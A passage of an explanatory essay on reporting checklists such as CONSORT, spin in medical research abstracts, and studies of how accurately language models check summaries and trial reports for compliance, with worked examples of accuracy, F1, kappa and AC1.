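Later researchers did run randomised experiments, assigning manuscripts instead of patients. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) reports one in which PLOS ONE asked half of the participating authors to complete ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research. Nobody checked their answers against the manuscripts. No paper in either group met every requirement. Of the 38 subitems, only the description of how the animals were kept clearly improved, from 52% of papers without the checklist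 request to 74% with it.

Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, gave authors at 46 journals a checklist tailored to their trial's design. The team had hoped for an improvement of 15 percentage points, but the confidence interval excluded any improvement above 10. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, instead emailed peer reviewers the ten most important and most neglected items, first for trial reports and then, in a separate experiment, for trial protocols.

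The approach that worked took more effort. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a doctoral student with expertise in CONSORT checked eight items in each manuscript and sent the authors specific requests. For example, the student asked them to state who was blinded instead of just calling the trial double-blind.

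| Experiment | What the journal did | Papers analysed | Items reported, with and without the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Asked authors for a completed checklist | 672 | Median 39.5% against 36.8% |
| Hopewell and colleagues | Gave authors a tailored checklist | 197 | 51% against 47%; difference 4 points (95% interval −2 to 10) |
| Speich and colleagues, reports | Reminded peer reviewers of ten items | 243 | 69.3% against 66.6%; difference 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
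| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Reminded peer reviewers of ten items | 178 | 46.1% against 45.6%; difference 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Blanco and colleagues | Had an expert check eight items and request changes | 24 | 7.0 against 5.7 of 8 items; adjusted difference 1.43 items (0.31 to 2.58) |

The last result comes from 24 manuscripts at one journal, BMJ Open. Editors rejected six of them after peer review, so the team had to estimate the final scores of those six. The difference almost disappeared under the most pessimistic assumptions, but those assumptions were extreme. Six of the nine manuscripts revised with the expert's requests reached full marks, compared with one of the nine revised without them, and that one already had full marks before revision.

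Checklists seem to help when somebody compares the text with the list and tells the writer what is missing. The expert needed an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, which is a real obstacle for a journal. It would be a much smaller obstacle for a developer who could give the job to a second model, provided that model checks accurately. All of these experiments measured completeness by counting reported items, and a paper could report several more items without its conclusions becoming any more honest.

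### Authors' answers and reviewers' answers

Some journals publish the checklists that authors fill in, so outsiders can compare them with the papers. Blanco, Biggane and Cobo (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors*, did this for 12 randomly chosen trials. Six needed a specialised version of CONSORT, which none of their authors had used. For the other six, the team checked six core items, and only one paper contained everything its authors had claimed on the checklist. In one case the authors had ticked the item on concealing the allocation, but they wrote only that someone picked a card "blindly" for each participant, which doesn't explain how they kept the assignment hidden.

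A larger comparison looks more reassuring. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared authors' own STROBE answers for 17 rheumatology papers with those of five independent reviewers and two language models. STROBE is a 22-item checklist for observational studies, which follow people without assigning them to treatments. Overall agreement was 85%, or 0.83 after correcting for chance. These figures pool all the raters, so they don't directly compare authors with reviewers, but most pairs of raters scored above 0.80.

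These two findings conflict less than they seem to. If an author and a reviewer had an independent 85% chance of agreeing on each item, they would agree on all six in only $0.85^6$, or 38%, of papers. That is about two papers in six, and Blanco's team found full agreement in one. Their six items were also difficult methods items, whereas STROBE includes easy ones, such as whether the paper gives its objectives.

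Bilgin and colleagues found lower agreement on methods too (0.80, against 0.84 for the rest), and agreement was much lower on a few items. Junior reviewers seemed more inclined to accept what the authors claimed, while the senior reviewer was stricter. The sample probably makes authors in general look better than they are, because only 17 of the 189 papers screened had a complete and accessible checklist, and all of them came from leading journals.

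If a model adds a completed checklist to its summary, it is reporting on its own compliance, as these authors did, and somebody still has to check each tick against the text.

### Instruction, audit and scoring

A developer who puts the CONSORT items into a model's instructions is using them to guide a writer, which is the purpose that Logullo and colleagues defend. An instruction to give the confidence interval is useful even if nobody assigns it a weight, sets a pass mark or calculates a total score.

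Checklists may work better for models than they did at journals, because a model would have the checklist before it started writing. The journals in these experiments introduced it at submission, peer review or revision, when the authors had already written the paper. According to Blanco and colleagues, an earlier trial of an online tool that guided authors while they wrote found a moderate improvement. But this argument relies on an analogy between models and human authors, and models may fail to follow instructions for different reasons.

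Schulz and colleagues warned in 2010 that a guideline might encourage some authors to report what it suggests instead of what they did, and they advised editors to check papers against trial protocols and registers. A similar check on a summary would start by comparing it with the paper itself.

However, the reply doesn't cover training. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each answer, and a score made by adding up checklist items is the kind of compliance score that Logullo and colleagues object to. Ranking models by the percentage of CONSORT items they meet is open to the same objection.

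The objection is weaker against an item-by-item audit. If a model gives the confidence interval in 90% of its summaries but mentions harms in only 40%, an auditor can see what needs fixing without deciding how much each item is worth. Puljak defends separate results for each item on similar grounds. The auditor does need a proper form, such as the one TRIPOD's developers published alongside their checklist, which breaks the items into yes-or-no questions and explains how to score them. For example, a paper has to describe its source of data explicitly, and a reference to another article isn't enough.

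Puljak also suggests requiring two independent assessors and a measure of their agreement. An audit should report that agreement for each item, because it can vary widely. In the PLOS ONE experiment, agreement was 0.90 on whether the title named the species, but −0.03, no better than chance, on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. An average over the whole checklist would hide how unreliable the answers to the second question were.

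The objection applies most strongly to the single compliance score, although even its critics find some use for totals. Schulz, Altman and Moher rejected the "quality score", but they also co-authored the Cochrane review, which pooled total scores from seven evaluations and found that endorsing journals scored higher by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. These positions are consistent because the review used totals to compare the completeness of reporting across hundreds of trials. Using a total to decide whether a particular summary is trustworthy is much riskier. Requiring an honest conclusion for a pass removes the worst effect of weighting all items equally, but it doesn't establish what the pass mark should be or show that the score measures anything a reader cares about.

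A developer could test whether summaries that score higher on a checklist inform readers better. Some clinicians would read a high-scoring summary of a trial, others a low-scoring summary of the same trial, and others the full paper. All of them would then estimate how well the treatment works. If the high-scoring summaries didn't bring readers closer to the full-paper estimates than the low-scoring ones did, there would be little reason to train a model to raise the score.

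## The case for writing rules against spin

Boutron's team randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read cancer abstracts with or without spin, and those who read the versions with spin rated the treatments as more beneficial. A smaller trial with physiotherapists in India also found that spin affected readers' views of a treatment, according to PLOS's *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle*. There is no comparable evidence that a higher checklist score gives readers a more accurate view.

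This is the main argument for a specification that forbids known distortions before it requires completeness. Another is that even a summary too short to cover the whole checklist can avoid claiming a benefit that the trial didn't find.

Several research teams want something similar for human authors. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, recommend adding specific instructions on avoiding spin to existing guidelines. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* goes further, asserting that current guidelines do not address spin at all. That claim is too strong for CONSORT 2025, which requires an interpretation consistent with the results, but this single line is much less detailed than the catalogues of spin.

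### Types of spin as prohibitions

*Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* adapted Boutron's catalogue of spin in trials to studies that don't assign treatments by chance, and found at least one type of spin in 107 of 128 abstracts (84%). These catalogues describe what authors did wrong. A rule for a model must also specify when a wording is wrong, and it helps to give an acceptable alternative. The first example below comes from the invented heart-drug trial, and the others come from the non-randomised studies.

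| Rule | Wording that breaks it | Acceptable wording |
|---|---|---|
| If the primary outcome was not significant, do not base the message on a secondary outcome or subgroup | "The drug helps heart patients walk further" | "The drug did not significantly reduce admissions. Walking distance, one of ten secondary outcomes, was better on the drug" |
| Do not claim equivalence from a non-significant difference | Mortality was "statistically similar" with two kinds of heart valve | "Survival at 20 years was 69% with mechanical valves and 57% with biological ones, but the estimate is too imprecise to show which is better" |
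| Do not use causal language for a non-randomised study | Valacyclovir "resulted in complete resolution of retinitis" | "Retinitis resolved after treatment with valacyclovir in a study of ten patients with no comparison group" |
| Do not leave out harms | Esomeprazole "is well tolerated and efficacious" | "In 22 patients (16%), esomeprazole may have caused side effects, mostly mild ones" |
| Do not recommend a treatment more strongly than the findings allow | "One should not hesitate to perform an osteotomy", from a study of 109 patients | No recommendation |

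The first rule allows secondary outcomes, which may matter a great deal to patients, but not in place of the primary result. It should also cover comparisons within one group, where authors report that patients improved on the treatment but ignore that the control patients improved about as much. Guo and colleagues found this in the results sections of 11 of the 51 abstracts they checked for spin.

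The rule against claiming equivalence needs an exception for equivalence and non-inferiority trials whose results stayed within their margin. In the heart-valve study, the hazard ratio was 1.21 with an interval from 0.79 to 1.86, which is compatible with a large advantage for either valve.

Causal language was the most common type of spin in the non-randomised studies, appearing in 68 of the 128 abstracts. The broad definition covered sentences in which the treatment acts on the outcome ("could shorten"), words such as "effective" and "improve", and phrases such as "this study shows that". It excluded statements that two things merely happened together, such as that patients "showed improvements" after treatment.

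It also exempted studies that used certain statistical methods to make up for the lack of random assignment. One is the propensity score, which lets researchers compare patients who had a similar estimated chance of receiving the treatment. This exemption seems too generous for a specification, because a propensity score can only balance characteristics that the researchers measured. A safer rule would let the model report a causal estimate together with the assumption behind it.

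Banning certain words wouldn't be enough. Camila Olarte Parra, a researcher in the doctoral programme MiRoR (2024), screened abstracts of observational studies and found that the main problem was a mismatch between aim and conclusion. Some authors set out to study a cause but concluded with an association, while others did the reverse. In some abstracts, neither the aim nor the conclusion used causal language, but the authors still suggested acting on the findings. A filter for words like "improve" would pass these abstracts, even though the advice makes sense only if the treatment causes the outcome.

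The rule on harms is worded as a prohibition, but it requires the same thing as the harms item in CONSORT for Abstracts, so rules against spin and reporting checklists overlap.

### Do complete abstracts contain less spin?

If complete abstracts reliably contained little spin, a developer could ask only for completeness and omit the rules against spin. Three studies measured both completeness of reporting and spin, but none tested whether more complete abstracts contained less spin.

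Guo and colleagues scored 182 trial abstracts published in five children's dentistry journals between 2015 and 2021 on the 16 journal items in CONSORT for Abstracts. They looked for spin only in the 51 whose primary outcome was not significant, and considered that sample too small to analyse factors associated with spin. Shirafkan, Moher and Mirabi (2024), in *The reporting quality and spin of randomized controlled trials of endometriosis pain*, looked for predictors of both the reporting quality score and spin, but in separate analyses. Galdino-Santos, Elagami and colleagues (2026), in *Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies*, examined reviews of fillings, crowns and other dental restorations.

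| Study | Sample | Completeness | Abstracts with spin | Link tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 182 trial abstracts | Mean 4.57 of 16 | 40 of 51 (78%) | No |
| Shirafkan and colleagues | 47 trial abstracts | Mean 9.59 of 16 | 12 of 18 (67%) or 15 of 21 (71%) | No |
| Galdino-Santos and colleagues | 26 systematic reviews | No total score | 24 of 26 (92%) | Only for single features |

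(The endometriosis paper gives one count of spin in its summary and the other in its results section. Both count abstracts with spin in the results and the conclusions.)

The first two rows are only weak evidence that more complete abstracts contain slightly less spin, because they compare two medical fields and the gap in spin is small enough to be due to chance. The teams also scored abstracts differently. Guo and colleagues gave credit for an item only if the abstract contained every part of it. The endometriosis team credited 38 abstracts with describing the participants and setting, although only 30 gave the eligibility criteria and 31 the setting, so it can't have required both.

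Both studies contain some evidence against relying on the completeness score, because abstracts with spun conclusions often passed the conclusions item, the one checklist item that should catch spin. In the dental sample, 154 of the 182 abstracts met this item and 28 failed it, but 39 had spin in their conclusions, so at least 11 abstracts with spun conclusions passed. In the endometriosis sample, only one abstract failed the item, so at least 11 with spun conclusions passed there too, even on the lower count.

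Galdino-Santos and colleagues measured associations between spin and individual features of a review. After adjustment for other factors, reviews that didn't report their funding had about twice as many types of spin in the abstract as reviews that declared they had none (ratio 2.10, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.59). Reviews without a structured abstract (one divided under headings such as "Methods" and "Results") had 56% more types of spin in the main text.

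The second result depends on very little data, because only two of the 26 reviews lacked a structured abstract. The funding result has more data behind it, since seven reviews didn't report their funding, but it is partly circular. The paper used a classification that counts failure to report conflicts of interest as spin, and authors who omit one disclosure may well omit the other. The paper also reports 69% more spin in abstracts that broke the journal's word limit, but its table shows no significant association.

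Even if complete reporting were associated with less spin, that wouldn't prove that completeness prevents spin, since careful authors may report more and exaggerate less. Requiring a model to name the funder wouldn't improve a conclusion the model had already got wrong.

A better argument for keeping some presence criteria alongside the prohibitions is that missing information makes a distortion harder to identify. Another MiRoR project compared how different review teams had judged the risk of bias in the same trials. The teams agreed only 70% of the time. They disagreed mostly because they interpreted the same information differently, usually where a trial report was incomplete or unclear. So even a specification that puts prohibitions first should require the primary outcome, its result and the confidence interval.

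### Agreement between human raters

It is hard to decide when a text has broken a prohibition. Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026), in *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, note that there is still no accepted checklist for spin in abstracts. They used a seven-item checklist to assess the abstracts of 160 trials of robotic devices, most of them for patients with neurological conditions. Two people rated each abstract independently, using expanded definitions of every item, after practising on five other trials.

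Raw agreement is the share of abstracts on which the two raters gave the same answer. Kappa adjusts this share for agreement expected by chance, and is reported here on the same scale that Khan's team used.

| Type of spin | Abstracts with it | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events not mentioned | 90% | 95.6% | 0.78 |
| Focus on significant outcomes other than the primary one | 30% | 83.1% | 0.60 |
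| Non-significant primary outcomes not reported | 53% | 76.3% | 0.53 |
| Primary outcomes left out | 49% | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Non-significant primary result presented as a benefit | 77% | 72.5% | 0.35 |
| Recommendation without a clinically important effect | 23% | 73.8% | 0.28 |
| Primary results favouring the control treatment left out | 1% | 92.5% | 0.10 |

The last row looks strange, but it follows from the formula

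$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. This type of spin was so rare that two raters who almost always answered "no" would agree about 92% of the time by chance. With $p_o=0.925$ and $p_e\approx0.917$, kappa is only about 0.10.

The other rows are more worrying for a specification, because raters agreed much less when they had to interpret a claim. They agreed best on whether the abstract mentioned adverse events, the item most like one in CONSORT. Unsupported recommendations for practice, which the Cochrane members ranked as the most misleading type of spin in an abstract, had a kappa of only 0.28.

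Tier and colleagues think that much of the disagreement came from trials that didn't name a primary outcome. Their results show that 72.5% of trials named one and 27.5% didn't, although their discussion mistakenly puts the share that didn't at 73%. When a trial didn't name one, the raters had to treat every outcome as primary, and some of these trials had more than 20. Tier and colleagues suggest using the first outcome in the methods section instead.

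Raters also confused "negative" results, which favour the control, with non-significant ones, and sometimes forgot whether a high score on a scale was good or bad. A developer could prevent many of these errors by giving the checker the primary outcome, its result and the direction of the scale.

Vague praise is harder to deal with. Raters couldn't agree on whether phrases such as "seems promising in gait rehabilitation" or "is a treatment option" were recommendations. They also needed a threshold for judging whether an effect was clinically important. None of the five practice trials gave one, so the team adopted an admittedly arbitrary 15%.

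The 97% figure depends partly on what counts as spin. Nine in ten abstracts did not mention adverse events, which some readers would call incomplete reporting rather than spin. However, 130 of the 160 abstracts (81%) had at least two types of spin, so they would still count as having spin if that item were dropped.

A more mechanical procedure may improve agreement. Shinohara, Suganuma and colleagues (2017), in *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry*, thought that earlier ratings of spin left too much to the investigators' judgement. They broke the decision into separate steps:

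1. Read only the abstract's conclusion and classify its claim as superiority, limited superiority or equal effectiveness.
2. Classify the primary outcomes in the full text as all significant, mixed or all non-significant.
3. Compare the two. A claim of superiority requires every primary outcome to be significant, limited superiority requires at least one, and equal effectiveness requires a successful non-inferiority trial.

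By this method, 20 of 60 psychiatry trials that claimed an effective treatment had overstated it. Kappa was 0.62 for classifying conclusions and 0.83 for results. These figures are encouraging, though they aren't directly comparable with those for the robotics trials because the tasks differed. Khan's team had agreed about as well in cardiology using ordinary spin ratings, so good agreement is possible without this procedure.

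Shinohara's test is simple, but it ignores harms and treats statistical significance as sufficient support for a claim, so it cannot detect when an effect is too small to matter. For example, one of the non-randomised studies reported a "significantly greater change" in patients who switched from a particular schizophrenia drug, but the difference was 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 7.

Numerical thresholds can also give inconsistent results. Galdino-Santos and colleagues called a confidence interval wide if its ends were more than 1.0 apart on a risk ratio or odds ratio. In the albumin review, the interval for patients with burns ran from 0.91 to 2.78, so it counts as wide. With the risks divided the other way round, the same data give an interval from 0.36 to 1.10, which doesn't count as wide. A rule about equivalence should instead use a margin that doctors consider important.

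Lists of banned words can also flag neutral language. According to PLOS, one group of researchers counted 25 words as hype and another counted 139, including "systematic" and "reproducible". Even the shorter list includes "supportive", which is neutral in "supportive care". Such a list is useful for finding sentences to check, but a model shouldn't lose marks just for using a word on it.

### A trial of instructions against spin

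Even a clear rule may not change what people write. Ghannad, Yang and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2021, which *Suboptimal reporting practices in biomedical research* (Ghannad, 2021) describes as a field trial at the BMJ's publishing group. Authors who had submitted research to BMJ Open received the usual comments from peer reviewers, and half also received short instructions on avoiding spin in the abstract's conclusion. Assessors who didn't know which authors had received the instructions then checked the revised conclusions.

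The team randomised 184 manuscripts and was able to assess 108 after revision, 54 in each group. Spin was present in 31 conclusions (57%) with the instructions and 34 (63%) without them. The difference was 6 percentage points in favour of the instructions, with a 95% confidence interval from 24 points in their favour to 13 points against. The *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin* titled its notice of the trial *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature*, which is fair, although the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. (To conclude that the instructions had no effect would itself be a form of spin.)

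Reviewers' comments could also conflict with the instructions. The diabetic neuropathy paper cites a study in which peer reviewers failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of reports, and 15% of reviewers asked authors to add some. An author could therefore receive general advice to avoid spin and a reviewer's specific request to make the conclusion more positive.

Editing seems to improve abstracts somewhat. HealthDay (2025) describes a study of 496 trial reports submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, many of which appeared in other journals after rejection. On average, the published abstracts were better than the submitted ones in 0.9 areas of quality. But every report went through a journal's editorial process, so we can't tell from the study how much authors would have improved their abstracts on their own.

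The BMJ Open trial suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a line such as "avoid spin", but it isn't strong evidence that more detailed rules would fail with a model. The authors in the trial had careers that might benefit from a positive result and, as with the journals' checklists, they received the instructions only after writing their conclusions. However, a user's request for an upbeat summary could push a model in the same direction as those reviewers pushed the authors.

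The expert's specific requests succeeded in Blanco's experiment at the same journal, which suggests that feedback should be more specific. For spin, this would mean quoting the offending sentence and the result that contradicts it. For the breast cancer abstract, the feedback might be: "You call treatment A at least as effective, but the interval allows a 14% higher rate of progression and the abstract gives no non-inferiority margin. Give the margin or remove the claim."

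## Can a machine check that a summary complies?

Experts like the one in Blanco's experiment are too slow to give such specific feedback on millions of summaries. A second model could instead compare each summary with the checklist and mark every criterion as met or missed, but the audit would be only as accurate as that model's answers.

Researchers have mostly tested such checkers on published trial reports and abstracts, not on model-written summaries. The checklist items are much the same, so the results are still a fair guide to which ones are easy or hard to check automatically.

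### Accuracy, F1 and kappa

Accuracy is the share of a checker's answers that are right. It can mislead when nearly all the answers should be the same. Suppose an auditor has a model check 100 summaries against ten criteria, which takes 1,000 answers. The summaries actually meet the criteria in 900 cases and miss them in 100:

| | Checker marks as met | Checker marks as missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
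| Actually met | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| Actually missed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The checker is right 910 times, so its accuracy is 91%. A program that marked every item as met without reading anything would have an accuracy of 90%. The checker finds only 20 of the 100 omissions, and the auditor would report 97% compliance when the true figure is 90%.

Two other measures expose the problem. Recall is the share of real omissions that the checker finds (20 of 100, or 20%), and precision is the share of its alarms that are real (20 of 30, or 67%). F1 combines them:

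$$F_1=2\times\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is 0.31 for omissions and 0.95 for criteria that the summaries meet. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.63, so the rare omissions count as much as the criteria met.

Kappa also falls. The checker and the truth would agree 87.6% of the time by chance ($0.9\times0.97+0.1\times0.03$), so kappa is $(0.91-0.876)/(1-0.876)$, or 0.27.

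Some researchers prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be very low for raters who almost always agree, as it was for the rarest type of spin in the robotics trials. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, as $2q(1-q)$ when there are two possible answers, where $q$ is the average share of "met" in the two sets of answers. Here $q$ is 0.935, so chance agreement is only 12% and AC1 is 0.90, even though the checker misses four omissions out of five and has a kappa of 0.27. An AC1 of 0.8 in one study therefore can't be compared with a kappa of 0.3 in another, and an auditor should also ask for the recall on omissions.

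### Two tests with opposite results

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on the text of 150 trials published between 2020 and 2025. Two methodologists had independently labelled each trial as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable on each of the 37 entries of CONSORT 2010, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. About 70% of the 5,550 labels were "compliant", and the rest were split almost evenly between the other two labels.

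Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best models, was right 80.6% of the time. Its F1 was 0.887 for compliant items, but no model scored above 0.385 for non-compliant ones, and GPT-4o managed only 0.166. The best kappa was 0.28, much like that of the imaginary checker above. (The summary figures don't quite fit together. Gemini's macro F1 is given as 0.634, but its score for compliant items and the best scores any model achieved on the other two labels average only 0.62. Perhaps the team averaged some figures over articles or items.)

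He and colleagues conclude that the models are not reliable enough to assess compliance on their own. They suggest letting a model clear the well-reported items so that experts can concentrate on the rest. This seems risky for omissions, because any that the model misses will be among the items it clears. It would be safer to have people also recheck a random sample of the passes. In the example above, 80 of the 970 passes are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about eight errors, enough to show the auditor that 97% was too high.

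The set-up may have made the models look worse than they are. Each model had to assess all 37 entries in one response and list only the non-compliant and inapplicable ones, so any entry it left out counted as compliant. The models also had no access to figures and tables, where authors put much of what CONSORT requires.

In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) got much better results from older models by asking about one item at a time and requiring a reason before each decision. On 50 trials, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 84% and an F1 of 0.89. They call this a macro F1, but it equals the F1 for reported items alone, so it should be compared with Gemini's 0.887, not its 0.634. If the figures pool all the items, they imply that GPT-4 caught roughly four in five omissions, but that about a third of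 the items it flagged as missing had been reported.

The separate questions probably helped, but the two teams also assessed different things. In the study by He and colleagues, methodologists judged whether a paper reported an item adequately. Srinivasan's reference labels came from experts who marked the sentences relevant to each item, and the team acknowledges that it checked whether information was present, not how good it was. Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same labels, so it isn't clear how much of the gap each difference explains.

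Srinivasan and colleagues then ran the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 21,041 trials, which shows an audit at this scale is at least practical. Four reviewers checked its answers for 70 of the papers and judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong. They could see the model's answers, which may have made them more lenient.

The team also had the model rate its own confidence. It was highly confident in 91% of its answers, and these were 92% accurate, while the F1 for the others was 0.31. Having a person check the less confident answers would be a safeguard that takes little work, though it may not work with every model. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) found that two versions of Google's Gemma were overconfident on CONSORT items.

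### Not reported or not applicable?

Some CONSORT items concern events that may never have happened, such as a change to the methods during the trial or a decision to stop early. If a paper doesn't mention a change, either there was none or the authors left it out.

Models in He's study often answered "not applicable" in such cases, and the team marked this as an error because it counted a paper's silence on an item as a failure to report. Srinivasan's team had the reverse problem, because GPT-4o-mini treated silence as a failure to report when the reviewers thought there had been nothing to report. The team dropped four items for this reason and says that doing so probably inflated the model's overall performance. He's team gives three of those four items as its examples of the opposite error.

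So the same answer from a model could be right in one study and wrong in the other. A specification has to settle which answer is right before anyone measures a checker's accuracy. Srinivasan's team plans to ask first whether the event occurred, then whether the paper reported it. For a summary, the first question is easier to answer because the checker can look at the paper. If the paper says that the heart-drug trial stopped early, the summary must say so too.

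### Finding a statement and judging it

A checker can confirm that a paper names its funder by finding one sentence, but it has to go through the whole text to establish that the paper doesn't. Judging whether a paper reports a checklist item adequately is even harder, because the checker must know what the item is for.

For example, the statement "a computer generated the random sequence" explains how the researchers produced the order of assignments, but not whether they concealed the allocation list from the staff enrolling patients. He and colleagues found that models often cited this kind of statement as evidence of proper concealment. In the second heart-drug trial, the enrolling staff could see the list, which was one of the trial's worst flaws.

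Bilgin and colleagues found the same divide in their STROBE study, which used ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in January 2026. Both models agreed perfectly with all five reviewers and the authors on whether a paper had an informative abstract, objectives, limitations and an overall interpretation. On how a paper dealt with patients lost to follow-up, agreement between Gemini and the senior reviewer was worse than chance (AC1 = −0.25). The senior reviewer could probably infer the answer from tables or flowcharts, while the models were instructed not to infer anything. The models may therefore have been following the rules more strictly than the reviewer, but the study had no correct answers to compare them against.

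A paper can contain an interpretation that its results don't support, so the perfect agreement on interpretation is less encouraging than it looks. The tests of spin detection address whether models can judge the interpretation itself.

Vague questions cause errors too. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* tested a range of open models on 4,272 questions about abstracts on COVID-19 and the prevention of depression. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, reached 85% accuracy when given five worked examples for each question. It did best mainly on questions that had the same answer for nearly all abstracts, and most of its errors came from misunderstanding the question.

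One abstract described the participants only as "children of parents with a history of depression". The experts accepted this as a statement of who was eligible. The model rejected it when given one or three examples but accepted it when given five. The experts agreed perfectly on whether an abstract gave the registration number, but their agreement on whether it described the trial's design was low (kappa 0.38). A machine can't be reliably right on an item like trial design until somebody defines the item better.

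The human ratings also disagreed in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), which had six models check 41 trials of medical AI against the 11 items that CONSORT-AI adds to CONSORT for such trials. The best version of GPT-4 agreed with a published review on 86.5% of items, but with the team's own ratings on only 81.6%. Those two sets of human ratings had a kappa of 0.65, so no checker could have fully matched both. The models averaged over 80% on items such as the system's purpose and output, but only 48.8%, about the same as tossing a coin, on whether the paper gave eligibility criteria for the input data (such as which scans were usable) as well as for patients.

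### Breaking items into smaller questions

An obvious remedy is to ask narrower questions. Jiang, Ying and colleagues turned CONSORT and SPIRIT (the guideline for trial protocols) into 119 multiple-choice questions in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial*, a study for the Peer Review Congress. One question is whether an article gives a drug's dose, its frequency, the length of treatment or none of these. Experts answered the questions for 200 articles, and the team tested GPT-4o on a fifth of them.

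GPT-4o's mean F1 was 0.856. Always choosing the most common answer to each question scored 0.764, so most of that score could be achieved without reading the articles. GPT-4o's scores on individual questions ranged from 0.495 to 1.

*SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the project, used GPT-5. A smaller model trained for the task first picked out the sentences relevant to each question, and GPT-5 then answered from those sentences, with an F1 of 0.822. This score doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4o, because the team seems to have revised its data in between. When experts picked the sentences, the F1 rose to 0.893. In a small trial with ten questions and ten articles, GPT-5 scored only 0.476 when it worked from the full text.

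GPT-5's agreement with the experts' answers (AC1 = 0.796) was similar to the agreement between two human annotators (0.782). But on the six test articles that allowed a more direct comparison, the model's AC1 was 0.684 and the two annotators' was 0.841. Even the human annotators agreed poorly on a few questions. Their agreement was lowest, at 0.33, on whether the researchers had planned an adjusted analysis in advance, which matters a great deal for spotting selective reporting.

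A 250-word summary should be much easier to check for completeness than a full paper because it has few sentences to search. Checking its claims is harder, because the checker has to search the full paper for the passage that supports each one. Even on short texts, a model's completeness scores can still differ from experts'. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, GPT-4o scored 20 surgical abstracts for completeness. Its three runs agreed closely with one another (0.91, where 1 is perfect), as did two experts (0.94), but concordance between the model's scores and the experts' was only 0.71.

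### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests are now old, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. The few tests with newer models don't settle the question.

*Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared assessments of the same 20 immunology trials by ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average compliance scores were 80.8% from ChatGPT, 64.4% from Gemini and 54.7% from Claude. With a pass mark of 90%, five papers passed on ChatGPT's scores and none on the other models' scores. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, was between 0.31 and 0.49.

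The study had no human ratings for comparison, so Claude may have been too strict or ChatGPT too lenient. The two models differed most on the item about why the trial ended, which may not apply, and the team scored inapplicable items as zero. They agreed almost completely on the item about interpretation, as they did in the STROBE study.

This is a serious problem for an audit because a company that chose its own checker could raise its published compliance by 26 percentage points without changing any summaries. An audit should therefore name the checking model and its version, and report how that model performed on a sample that people also marked.

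Repeating the check with the same model wouldn't reveal that the model is too strict or too lenient, because it can make the same error each time. In the STROBE study, ChatGPT-5.2's repeated runs agreed with one another at an AC1 of about 0.9.

| Test | Models | Sample | Human reference | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 16, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 | 150 trials, 37 entries | Two methodologists and an arbitrator | F1 for omissions at most 0.385 |
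| Srinivasan and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 2 | 50 trials, 37 entries | Expert labels on sentences | Accuracy 84% at best |
| *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* | Mixtral-8x22B and other open models | 4,272 questions on abstracts | Ratings from two earlier studies | Accuracy 85% at best |
| *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 | 41 trials, 11 items | A published review and the team's own ratings | Agreement 86.5% and 81.6% at best |
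| Jiang and colleagues, first version | GPT-4o | 119 questions, a fifth of 200 articles | One or two experts per article | F1 0.856, against 0.764 for the commonest answer |
| Jiang and colleagues, full version | GPT-5, Qwen-2.5 | 119 questions, part of 200 articles | One or two annotators per article | F1 0.822 with GPT-5 |
| Bilgin and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 17 observational studies, 34 entries | Five reviewers and the authors | AC1 0.826 across all raters, people included |
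| Tsybulnik and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 trials, 37 entries | None | Compliance of 81%, 64% and 55% for the same papers |

### Checking by program

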